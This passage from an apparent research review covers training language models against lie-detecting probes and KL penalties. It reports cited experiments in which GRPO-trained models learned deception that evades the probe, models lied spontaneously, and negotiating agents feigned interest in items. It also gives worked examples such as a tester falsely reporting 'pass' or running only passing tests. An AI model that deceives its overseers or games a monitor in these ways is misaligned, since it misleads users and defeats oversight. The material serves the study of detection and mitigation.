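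Cundy and Gleave tested the labelling scheme on DolusChat, a set of 65,000 invented conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one, a fault has caused an app to recommend unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. They defined a deceptive reply as one that the preceding context directly contradicts, which leaves out most replies that are true but misleading.

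They used 5% of the pairs to train the probe and set its threshold, another 5% for the final evaluation, and the remaining 58,500 to train the model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A simple rule stood in for the reviewers, giving a truthful reply a reward of +1, a lie the probe missed +2, and a lie the probe caught −1. So the cheap reviewer prefers a lie to the truth, as a user might prefer a false report of success, while the expert strongly prefers the truth.

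The rule then chose between the two replies at random, with probabilities that depend on their rewards. If $R_t$ is the reward for the truthful reply and $R_d$ the reward for the deceptive one, the probability of choosing the truth is

$$P(\text{truth}) = \frac{e^{R_t}}{e^{R_t} + e^{R_d}}.$$

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time. (The 2025 paper gives 5% for detected lies, which does not match its own rewards.)

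Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies. They then either applied DPO to the preference pairs or trained a reward model on them and used it to train the policy with GRPO. They used GPT-4o to classify the final model's replies as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels in 91% of cases.

With GRPO, the result depended sharply on the detector's true positive rate. Below about 70–75%, more than 85% of the model's replies were deceptive, and nearly all of them passed the detector used in training. An appendix puts this threshold nearer 60%, so its exact location is uncertain. With DPO, the deception rate rose only gradually as the detector weakened and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. The same contrast appears in three runs that the researchers examined more closely, on 100 prompts each.

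| Training | Lies caught by the detector during labelling | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model already deceived in 22% of its replies, often where the context said someone was forcing the assistant to lie. The rate after DPO was just under 25%, so training did little harm but did not make the model honest. The GRPO run with the 95% detector deceived less than the original model. These runs all used the same KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, GRPO produced more deception when the detector caught about 70% of lies.

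A developer might accept this risk because a probe can help experts catch more lies without reviewing more responses. Suppose 10% of 120,000 responses are lies. In an example from Cundy and Gleave's appendix, a probe trained on about 300 lies catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. Experts examine 18,000 responses in total, including those they label to train the probe. A lie then earns an average reward of −0.4, compared with 1 for truth. If the experts instead checked 18,000 responses at random, they would catch only 15% of lies, and a lie would earn 1.55 on average. The probe loses its advantage if the model learns to evade it.

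### Why DPO and GRPO differed

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples eight replies to each prompt and scores them with the reward model, so the policy gets direct feedback on which lies get past the detector. DPO doesn't explore during training. For each prompt, it uses one truthful and one deceptive reply, both written in advance by other models, and the two differ in many ways besides the feature that got the lie past the detector.

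DPO can still learn how often reviewers prefer the deceptive reply. They would prefer it in 12% of pairs if the detector caught every lie and in 73% if it caught none. Between these extremes, the rate falls linearly as the detector's true positive rate rises, and it is about 30% at a true positive rate of 70%. Cundy and Gleave observe that DPO's deception rates are much closer to this line than GRPO's are, which suggests that DPO largely failed to learn which lies the detector misses.

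The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of exploration. The GRPO runs also had a separate reward model and a small bonus for varied output, while the DPO runs had neither. Running DPO on fresh replies ranked by the same reward model would help separate these causes.

### Which lies pay

If a detector catches a fraction $p$ of lies, a lie chosen at random from the data earns on average

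$$2(1-p) - p = 2 - 3p.$$

The expected reward for a lie exceeds the reward of 1 for truth only if $p$ is below one third. At a true positive rate of 70%, a random lie earns −0.1 on average, so training should strongly favor honesty. Yet at about that rate, GRPO produced policies that lied most of the time.

The 70% catch rate is an average over the lies in the data set, and training can change which kinds of lies the model tells. For example, if the detector caught 90% of one kind of lie and 10% of another, and the first kind made up three quarters of the data set, the average would be 70%.

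| Kind of lie | Share of lies in the data | Caught | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily caught | 75% | 90% | −0.7 |
| Seldom caught | 25% | 10% | 1.7 |
| All lies together | 100% | 70% | −0.1 |

The kind of lie that the detector seldom catches earns 0.7 more reward than the truth. A policy that learns to tell the two kinds apart will tell only this kind, and the detector will then catch just 10% of its lies. Here too, to deter lying, the detector must catch each kind of lie that the policy can recognise more than a third of the time.

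In this experiment, however, the policy could learn the difference only through the reward model, which had to learn it from the preference data. With a true positive rate of 70%, the detector misses about 17,550 of the 58,500 lies. At 99%, it misses only about 585. Cundy and Gleave measured the effect with a second type of reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of the noisy choices between replies. When the detector caught 70% of lies, this model recognised about 55% of the lies the detector missed. When the detector caught 88%, the model recognised about 35% of the missed lies, and with a nearly perfect detector it recognised almost none.

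The policy's deception rate fell from about 90% with the 70% detector to about 25% with the 88% detector. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest change in recognition fully explains the drop. Part of the explanation may be that GRPO moves probability towards whichever kind of reply earns more reward, so a small change in the reward model can reverse the outcome.

With the same detector, the better-informed reward model generally led to more deception, and the detector needed a higher true positive rate before the policy became honest. Some of the protection from an accurate detector therefore exists because the reward model has not learned the detector's remaining mistakes. A more capable reward model might learn them from fewer examples, and a direct penalty would remove this part of the protection entirely.

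### Larger models

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment with Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion. They used CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, and adjusted the KL penalty during training so that models of every size moved about equally far from their reference policies. Their main measure was undetected deception, the share of all replies that are deceptive and score below 0.999 on the probe.

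With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The decline with size was statistically robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, although the researchers ran the 405-billion-parameter model only once. The Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend.

The fall from 34% to 14% cannot all be credited to the detector, because larger models were also more honest to start with. Before any of this training, deception rates were around 80% in the smallest models and below 20% in the largest. Probes became slightly more accurate with model size, which helped reduce deception. But with weaker detectors, larger reward models also became better at preferring undetected lies, which should have increased it. In a statistical analysis, the reference model's deception and the reward model's preference for undetected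 lies were associated with the final deception rate to a similar degree in most settings.

In the new experiments, deception also rose less abruptly as the detector weakened. At a true positive rate of about 70%, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model deceived in 57.5% of replies under the earlier study's judging instructions, and in 74% under stricter instructions that caught more omissions. Where the two sets of instructions disagreed, human labels usually matched the stricter one. Both figures are lower than the 85% or more in the first study. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the different KL control and shorter training of the reward model account for most of the difference. These results do not support treating 70–75% as a universal safety threshold.

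### Rejecting flagged replies without review

Cundy and Gleave proposed a version of the scheme without expert review, which is the expensive part. Every flagged reply receives −1, whether or not it is deceptive. For a typical detector, this saves 48,600 expert labels. In their preliminary runs, results resembled those of the full scheme until the true positive rate passed 90%, when deception sometimes rose again. They suggested that the growing number of false positives gave the reward model extra information about the detector.

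The larger study did not reproduce that rise. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10–20% in both versions. Automatic rejection still worked in a test where the probe wrongly flagged about half of honest replies.

The reward rule helps explain this surprising result. A flagged honest reply and a flagged lie both earn −1, so each is equally likely to be chosen over the other. But the half of honest replies that are not flagged still usually beat the lie. If the probe catches 99% of lies, flags 50% of honest replies and makes the two errors independently, the truthful reply wins about 69% of comparisons. That is a much weaker signal than the 87% under expert review, but it still favours honesty.

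This tolerance depends on every comparison being between a truthful reply and a lie. If most training pairs contain two honest replies, as they might for a fairly honest team, false alarms would determine the outcome of many comparisons and train the model to avoid whatever sets off the probe.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

A developer who has no labelled lies for the task at hand may need to use a probe trained on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on two other data sets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and applied them to DolusChat. MASK contains questions that pressure the model to contradict known facts, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple true or false statements. With thresholds that catch 90% of lies, these probes led to about as little undetected deception as the original probe but raised many more false alarms.

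| Model | Probe trained on | Honest replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% |

A probe can also become less accurate when a different model writes the replies, even if the questions stay the same. The replies in DolusChat came from frontier models. The researchers trained a probe on those replies, then applied it to text written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model itself. At high true positive rates, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies as lies. Training it on the Llama model's own text largely solved this problem.

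More worryingly, the probe missed most lies that the models told without an instruction to deceive. The researchers usually included such an instruction when collecting deceptive replies from the models themselves, but about 9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's lies and 4% of the 70-billion-parameter model's came without one. At the usual threshold, the probe flagged only 9% of these spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger. It scored a spontaneous lie above the truthful reply to the same prompt in only 53–72% of cases, where 50% is chance, compared with 90–100% for instructed lies.

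The spontaneous lies were subtle. Some revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful reply, so disputed labels may explain part of the gap. Still, a high true positive rate on instructed lies is weak evidence that a probe will catch lies that arise because they earn reward.

### Using a probe as the reward

Direct rewards from probes have worked in some experiments on hallucination, where a model makes false or unsupported claims without necessarily trying to deceive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had checked claims with a web search. When a probe marked a claim as doubtful, the model in training chose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and other probes graded the retractions and corrections. The grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma-3-12B,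 so the model in training could not raise its reward by altering its own activations. Each probe score cost about one ninetieth as much as a check by Gemini.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 35 from inserted corrections improving what the model wrote next, and 13 from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes when the model is in use, as well as during training.

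Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, applied the idea to a team of three agents that answers questions from supplied documents. A planner clarifies the question, a selector picks the relevant documents and a generator writes the answer. They share one frozen model, but each has its own adapter. A small neural network, which the researchers call a critic, reads the strength of certain activations while the generator answers and estimates the risk $H$ that the answer is false. All three agents receive the same reward,

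$$R = \alpha R_{\text{task}} - \lambda H,$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ measures the overlap with a reference answer, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the weights.

With Qwen3-8B, 21.2% of the team's answers on a benchmark of unsupported claims contained at least one such claim, compared with 32.0% for the strongest competing multi-agent system. With two Llama models, the team's rate was lower by 5.6 and 3.3 percentage points. The competing system differs in other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the critic's effect on hallucination. Removing the critic from Jia and colleagues' system, however, lowered its average overlap score by 2.6 points.

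The critic was weak. Its AUC on new pairs of true and false answers was about 76%, meaning it gave a false answer a higher risk than a true one about 76% of the time. It may have been good enough because the task reward gave the generator little reason to add unsupported claims, whereas Cundy and Gleave's reviewers rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. Jia and colleagues showed that a probe can improve a team's answers, but they did not test whether agents would evade the probe when lying earns more reward.

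### Whose activations to read

Cundy and Gleave and the scaling study both trained single models to answer a user, so it is an inference that their findings also apply to messages within a team.

To test whether the tester is lying, a probe should read the tester's activations while the test log is still in the tester's context. The coordinator's activations are less useful because the coordinator never had the log in its context. If the coordinator repeats the false "pass" in good faith, a well-functioning probe on its activations should find no deception. A critic that reads only the last agent, like the one in Jia and colleagues' team, could miss the tester's lie for the same reason.

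When the training program has the log, a coach that compares the log with the message may be a better choice than a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues expect text-reading monitors to outperform probes on DolusChat, because the evidence of every lie is in the conversation. The case for a probe is stronger when the sender's knowledge comes from its training or when no one has recorded what it saw.

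If all agents share the same weights, one probe can score all their messages. But testers and coordinators write different kinds of messages, so the trainer should measure the probe's error rates separately for each role. Shared weights also allow evasion to spread, because an update that teaches the tester to write lies that pass the probe also changes the model that writes the coordinator's messages. With separate models, what one agent learns does not directly alter the others, but each model needs its own probe, because a probe's weights have no meaning when applied to another model's activations. If the agents instead use separate adapters on a common frozen model, a single probe can score all their messages through the frozen model, while each agent's training changes only its own adapter.

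Team training is usually on-policy, as GRPO was in the experiment where evasion became common. A more cautious design would collect alternative messages at the same point in a run, use the probe to help label them, and train on the pairs with DPO. It is unknown whether DPO would keep its advantage in a team. Repeating the process with new messages after each round would restore some of the exploration that DPO lacks.

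The probe's training examples should include messages the team wrote, preferably including lies it told without being instructed to. Such lies may be scarce at the start of training. If the probe detects only 9% of the tester's spontaneous lies, as in the smaller Llama model, the penalty must exceed 3.3 to outweigh the 0.3 gained from a false "pass", even with no false alarms. If it detects only 2%, the penalty must exceed 15.

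### False alarms across a run

A probe checks an agent's answer to a single question once, but it may have to check dozens of messages exchanged by a team. If a probe wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of honest messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 honest messages is $1-(1-f)^{20}$.

The table applies this formula to the rates from the scaling study, all measured with 90% of lies caught. It also shows the smallest penalty λ that would deter the tester's false "pass" at those rates, and what a run of 20 honest messages would then lose on average.

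| Probe | Honest messages flagged | Honest runs with a false alarm | λ must exceed | Average charge per honest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DolusChat | 0.3% | 6% | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, DolusChat | 1.9% | 32% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Llama, MASK | 3.7% | 53% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Llama, TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 95% | 0.39 | 1.1 |
| Qwen, MASK, lowest rate | 43% | Almost 100% | 0.64 | 5.5 |

The required penalty changes little across the first four rows, but the total charge grows more than fiftyfold. At a 14% false positive rate, a completely honest team loses more than the maximum team reward of 1. A trainer who rejected every run with a flagged message would discard 6% of honest runs in the first row and 95% in the fourth.

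Expert review avoids these unfair penalties but may take too much labour. If 1% of 20,000 messages are lies, every probe in the table catches about 180 of those 200 lies. The first probe also flags about 60 honest messages, so three quarters of its flags are correct. The probe with a 14% false-positive rate flags nearly 2,800 honest messages, so only about one in 16 of its flags is correct.

The probe's errors within a real run are unlikely to be independent, since the messages share a task, a style and often a sender. If false alarms cluster, they will affect fewer honest runs, but those runs will contain several. The average penalty stays the same, but some teams are penalised repeatedly for one harmless habit of phrasing. Counting false alarms over complete honest runs would reveal this problem, which can't be seen by testing the probe on isolated messages.

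## Holding agents close to a reference policy

A KL penalty doesn't require a lie detector or any judgement about honesty. It protects honest reporting only to the extent that the reference policy, an earlier version of the model, reported honestly. Many trainers already include one to keep the model's language fluent.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single decision, the KL divergence is

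$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)},$$

where $x$ runs over the available options. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy favours options that the reference seldom takes.

Suppose the reference tester, having seen a build fail, still reports "pass" 5% of the time. The false report earns 0.7 on average and the honest one 0.4. If the trained tester lies with probability $q$, its objective is

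$$J(q) = 0.4 + 0.3q - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{0.05} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.95}\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\,e^{0.3/\beta}.$$

The best policy's odds of lying are therefore the reference's odds multiplied by $e^{0.3/\beta}$. With any number of options, the rule is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for option $x$ and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of beliefs, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for an agent's complete sequence of steps.

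The table shows how often the best policy lies, for the 5% reference and for two others.

| β | Odds of lying multiplied by | Reference lies 0.1% of the time | Reference lies 5% | Reference lies 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.13% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 0.18% | 8.8% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.0% | 51% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 29% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

Every entry is higher than the reference's rate. As long as lying earns more than telling the truth, the penalty limits the effect of that incentive but doesn't remove it, and no value of β makes the tester more honest than the reference.

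The penalty works better alongside an honesty term. If a deduction for detected lies cuts the tester's gain from lying from 0.3 to 0.05, the best policy at β = 0.1 lies 8% of the time instead of 51%, even though lying still brings more reward. But once honesty brings more reward, the penalty starts to preserve the reference policy's remaining lies. If the honest report gets 0.3 more reward than the false one, a tester whose reference policy lies 5% of the time will lie 0.3% of the time at β = 0.1 and 3.8% at β = 1.

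### What the penalty costs and what it misses

The formula holds back useful discoveries in the same way it holds back lies. If the reference tries a better repair method 5% of the time and the method earns an extra 0.3 in reward, the best policy at β = 1 uses it only 6.6% of the time. A β high enough to hold back the false "pass" may also keep the team from learning much.

A fluent lie also adds little KL divergence. A tester that always lies, in the words the reference would have used for the same lie, has a divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.30, almost exactly what the lie gains, which is why the best policy at that setting lies about half the time. By comparison, a change of style that makes each token of a 50-token message half as likely under the reference as under the trained policy has a divergence of about 35 and a penalty of 3.5. The KL penalty therefore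 discourages strange language much more strongly than it discourages a plausible false report.

Some trainers limit the distance directly by stopping once the policy has moved a set amount. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early. It also cites a finding that a penalty yields more measured reward at a given distance but no more true reward. Like β, a distance limit can fail to prevent lying, since a limit of 3.0 on the tester's report leaves room for the tester to lie every time.

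Replacing the reference during training weakens the protection further. If the trainer makes the latest policy the new reference after each round, and each round reaches its optimum, the multipliers compound. Five rounds at β = 0.5 give the same 51% lying rate as one round at β = 0.1.

### Why one β can mean different things

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which also changes how strongly the KL penalty counts. In *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show that for large groups, the penalty's effective weight is its coefficient β times that standard deviation. When nearly all attempts earn the same reward, the standard deviation is small, so the penalty has little influence. They also find that GRPO's original penalty behaves like the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which leads to a different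 optimal policy.

If each of two options has a fixed reward, the option with the higher reward ends up with a probability of at least $1/(1+\beta^2)$, however small its advantage. Noise in the rewards keeps the standard deviation higher and preserves more of the penalty. The next table applies Vojnovic and Yun's large-group condition to the tester with the 5% reference.

| β | Lying rate without rescaling | GRPO, every run earns 0 or 1 | GRPO, each report always earns its average |
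|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 11% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 8.8% | 30% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 85% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 93% | 99.8% |

A β of 1 can therefore keep the tester close to its reference policy or let it lie more than half the time, depending on details that published comparisons of β seldom include. Vojnovic and Yun observe that when β is 0.04, then the default in a widely used training library, the result may mostly reflect the reward. A trainer who wants the penalty to restrain lying should either leave out the division by the standard deviation or measure how far the policy has moved from the reference instead of relying on β.

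### Varying β while training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave provide the most direct evidence that a KL penalty can restrain deception. In their GRPO runs, they varied the penalty's weight, β, at two detector settings. Their reference policy, the model fine-tuned on the preferred replies, seldom lied, although some of those replies were lies.

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies and β below 0.05, about 90% of the trained model's replies were lies that the detector missed. As β rose, the deception rate fell towards zero. The detector and the reward scheme were the same throughout, so the drop came from keeping the model closer to an honest reference.

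Very low values of β also damaged the language. At β = 0.001, the replies followed one template, opening with a bracketed note about responding with caution and then a vague reference to initial reports. At 0.1, the default in the other experiments, they were varied and fluent. The template suggests that some evasive lies depended on wording the reference policy would rarely produce. If so, the penalty could discourage those lies more than it would a tester's plain "all tests pass", which is false because of a single ordinary word.

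β mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies. The reward model had few undetected lies to learn from, so agents probably had little incentive to lie, and the penalty had little to counter.

They also report that DPO, unlike GRPO, was not significantly affected by β, with deception below 10% even when β was extremely low. However, they ran the DPO test with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, and GRPO was not very sensitive to β at that detection rate either. It is therefore unclear whether DPO would need a strong penalty with a weaker detector.

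Cundy and Gleave recommend strong regularisation towards a trusted, honest reference, but doubt that it is practical in frontier training, because developers of reasoning models use ever lower values of β. The tester's arithmetic shows why strong regularisation conflicts with long reinforcement learning, which is meant to produce successful behaviour that the starting model rarely shows. A penalty strong enough to stop rare lies from becoming common would also hold back those successes.

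### The bargaining agents' weak anchor

Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite their bargaining agents' loss of honesty as evidence that maximising profit leads to deception even with an explicit anchor to the base model. But they gave the anchor a weight of only 0.001, which is a hundredth of Cundy and Gleave's default and a fiftieth of the value below which undetected lies became dominant in the runs with the 68% detector.

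The bargaining study's reward scaling weakened the anchor further. The researchers ranked the 16 attempts at each scenario by profit and computed the advantages from the ranks. When there are no ties, moving up one rank adds about 0.22 to an attempt's advantage, more than 200 times β, however small the difference in profit.

The two studies use different rewards, references and methods of computing the penalty, so the ratio of their β values is only a rough guide. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried only one weight, so their result shows that training with a KL penalty does not guarantee honesty, but not that a strong penalty would have failed. It is consistent with the runs in which Cundy and Gleave lowered β.

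Even a strong penalty would have addressed only part of the problem, because much of the damage after self-play came from a few digits in the offers rather than the wording of the messages. A policy can change those digits and stay close to its reference, even when the change deprives the other side of the whole benefit of the deal.

### Language drift in negotiation

Researchers kept negotiating agents close to human language before the KL penalty became standard for language models. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues and then practised negotiating for points. When reinforcement learning updated both agents, their messages drifted from human language.

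Lewis and colleagues kept their agent's language close to human language without a KL penalty. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning against a fixed partner that imitated people, and after every four updates they trained it once on human dialogue. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts what people write, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

The agent trained against the fixed partner did worse against people. It averaged 7.1 points to the fixed partner's 4.2, but 4.3 to people's 5.0, and fewer of its negotiations with people ended in agreement than the purely imitative model's. The goal-driven agents tended to repeat the same demand, which worked on the fixed partner but made people walk away.

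Staying close to human language did not keep the agents honest either. They sometimes pretended to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then gave it up as if making a concession. Lewis and colleagues noted that the people in their data were generally honest, so a deceptive message would have a low probability under the imitative model but might earn a high reward. This is the same trade-off between probability and reward that β controls.

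Their strongest agents also planned during the conversation by generating ten candidate messages, simulating how the negotiation might continue after each, and sending the one with the highest expected score. If the model has a 5% chance of producing a lie each time, ten independent candidates will include at least one lie 40% of the time. Selection can therefore make rare lies more common without further changes to the model's weights, and a KL penalty applied during training does not constrain this selection.

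*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019) used the same negotiation data and reported perplexity separately from reward. The separate perplexity score shows when the language drifts, but a lie can score as well as a true statement if it is well written.

### Cicero's plans and promises

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a program that negotiates with human players in a seven-player board game in which players form and break alliances. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average. Cicero used separate methods to control its moves and its messages.

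Cicero's planning algorithm predicted each player's move policy by weighing expected success against the KL divergence from a model of human play. It uses the same exponential rule as the tester's best policy. Self-play used the same kind of KL penalty, because earlier programs trained without one played in ways that human allies did not expect. When Cicero chose its own move, it gave the penalty a small weight of 0.003, so it could depart from human habits where those were poor strategy.

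Cicero's dialogue model was trained without reinforcement learning. It learned to imitate human messages, given the moves that the sender and receiver appeared to intend. To label those intentions, Bakhtin and colleagues used a second model, trained only on exchanges that a lie detector had judged truthful. The dialogue model therefore learned to write what an honest player with the given plan would write. If they had labelled each message with the move the player actually made, the model could have learned to pair a planned attack with a friendly promise. During play, Cicero gave the dialogue model its real plan for the current turn.

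Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version given the game state but no plan. A filter then removed some of the messages that contradicted the plan. On a test set, it caught 65% of the messages it was meant to catch.

Cicero could still mislead other players. It recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could make a sincere promise and then drop it. Its stated intentions for later turns came from a model of human behaviour rather than its own planning. Another filter blocked messages that would reduce the value of its intended move, such as those revealing an attack to its victim. Such a filter helps a program keep its plans private, but it can also leave other players with a false impression.

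Bakhtin and colleagues called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke with, while acknowledging that some messages contradicted its plans. Peter Park and colleagues disagreed, arguing in a 2023 survey of AI deception that Cicero had broken agreements and deceived other players deliberately. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because Cicero's design ties a message to its plan at the moment of sending, whereas an ally judges the message by the move that follows. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero wins most games but has not mastered communication. It lists both consistency between words and actions and the use of communication to deceive among the abilities that mastery requires, so its finding concerns skill and does not settle whether Cicero was honest.

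Anchoring Cicero to human play made its moves compatible with those of human partners. But people playing Diplomacy often lie, so what honesty Cicero had came mainly from tying its messages to its plans.

### Choices for a team

None of these experiments trained a cooperative team of language-model agents under different KL penalties, so the advice for teams is inferred from the formula and from related settings.

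The trainer can give each role its own reference policy, since good test reports and good code call for different models or at least different prompts. Each role can also have its own penalty weight, β. For example, a β of 0.5 keeps a tester close to its honest habits, while a β of 0.05 leaves a programmer room to improve. If the roles share parameters, the trainer can still apply a separate β to the tokens each role writes, but an update for the programmer may also change the tester's behavior.

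Anchoring only the tester is not enough, because the reference policy's honesty depends on what it has just read. Suppose the coordinator learns to add to its messages that the whole team is counting on a pass, and this raises the reference tester's lying rate from 5% to 20%. At β = 0.5, the tester's best policy then lies 31% of the time instead of 8.8%. The tester incurs no penalty for the change in its reference, and the coordinator may have changed only a few words. The trainer therefore needs to anchor the coordinator's messages too, and to measure the reference's honesty in conversations from the trained team.

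Cicero went further and used one joint reference for all players' moves during self-play. Self-play did not include simulated conversations, and a joint model of human moves preserved the coordination that talking would have produced. Language-model agents that exchange real messages need this less, because each agent's reference can take the conversation so far as input. A joint reference could help when agents act at the same time without seeing one another's choices.

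Another option is to penalise only changes in messages, not changes in actions. The team can then find new ways to repair a program while its reports keep their old form. But a tester could learn to run only the tests it expects to succeed and then write "all tests pass". The reference policy might have written the same words given that log, so the message incurs almost no KL penalty, even though the choice of tests is deceptive. The bargaining agents' bland messages and aggressive offers suggest the same weakness. A trainer who leaves actions unpenalised should at least keep a check on those that produce evidence for others, such as running tests and saving logs.

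The reference may be dishonest, especially in negotiation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf models before any training on the game. When one side knew both price limits and the other did not, the informed side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on a 0–4 honesty scale, where 1 means misleading without technically lying. Anchoring an agent to such a model preserves its tendency to mislead. In the first table, when the reference lies 40% of the time, the tester still lies 47% of the time even at β = 1.

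It is safer to make the reference honest before reinforcement learning begins, for example by fine-tuning it on honest messages for each role. The trainer should then measure how often it lies under the temptations the team will face. Reducing the reference's lying rate from 5% to 0.1% lowers the best policy's rate at β = 0.1 from 51% to 2%. To get the same result with the 5% reference, the trainer would need an honesty term that makes telling the truth earn more reward than lying.

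## Testing whether agents became honest or learned evasion

Training against a lie detector usually lowers the share of messages it flags. This happens if agents lie less, but also if the detector misses more of their lies. If a share $d$ of messages is deceptive, and the detector has a true positive rate $p$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share it flags is

$$F = dp + (1-d)f.$$

Suppose a tester lies about half of all failing builds, and the detector catches 90% of these lies and flags 1% of honest reports. After training, the detector flags 5% of reports, a result that two very different testers could produce.

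| Tester | Reports that are lies | Lies caught | Reports flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 90% | 45.5% |
| After training, if it became more honest | 4.5% | 90% | 5% |
| After training, if it learned evasion | 90% | 5.4% | 5% |

The trainer sees only the last column. Measuring $p$ before training does not help, because training may have changed it. The trainer needs an estimate of $d$ that does not come from the detector.

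### Detector scores after training

Cundy and Gleave could tell whether a model had become honest or learned evasion because every prompt in their data set contains the relevant facts. They collected replies from three trained models to the same 100 prompts and compared the probe's scores for those replies with its scores for the truthful and deceptive replies in the data set. The probe read a frozen copy of the original model.

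The GRPO model trained with a 95% detector lied in 8% of replies, yet its detector scores were distributed much like those of honest text. Similar scores alone would therefore not have proved that the model was honest. The test used only 100 prompts, so the true rate of lying could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

The GRPO model trained with a 57% detector lied in 93% of replies. Almost all of its replies scored below the threshold used in training, yet many scored well above honest answers. This may be because the labelling scheme gave a lie just below the threshold the same reward as one with a perfectly honest score, so the model had little incentive to lower its scores further. A penalty that rises smoothly with the score would keep rewarding lower scores, and the model's lies might then no longer score above honest answers.

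A lower threshold would therefore recover many of this model's lies, at the price of more false alarms. On the original data, the trade-off looked like this:

| Honest replies flagged | Lies in the data set caught | Honest runs of 20 messages with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 68% | 2% |
| 1% | About 91% | 18% |
| 10% | About 99% | 88% |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. The middle column does not apply to the trained model, because that model's lies score differently from those in the data set. The trainer would have to measure the catch rate again on the trained model's replies.

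Whether a lower threshold is worth the additional honest replies it flags depends on how often the model lies. In the next table, the lower threshold catches 80% of each model's lies and flags 10% of its honest replies. Those two rates are invented, but the lie rates come from the experiment.

| Model | Lies per 1,000 replies | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
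| GRPO, 57% detector | 930 | 744 | 7 | 99% |
| DPO, 82% detector | 150 | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| GRPO, 95% detector | 80 | 64 | 92 | 41% |

The DPO model's scores were also clearly raised, but Cundy and Gleave warn that a lower threshold would produce many false alarms because 85% of the model's replies were truthful. A trainer therefore needs to know roughly how often a model lies before choosing the threshold. If the trainer then uses the lower threshold in another round of training, the agents can adapt to it too.

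### Check reports against facts withheld from the grader

The most direct test compares messages with facts that the sender had but the training grader never did. If the sender lacked those facts too, the test would count honest mistakes as lies. In the build example, the trainer would set aside some failing builds whose faults appear in the tester's log but that the automatic grader would miss, and others whose faults it would catch. A neutral knowledge check can confirm that the tester understood the log.

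| Tester | Lies when the grader would catch the fault | Lies when the grader would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what it believes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Predicts the grader's verdict | Rarely | Often |
| Lies regardless | Often | Often |

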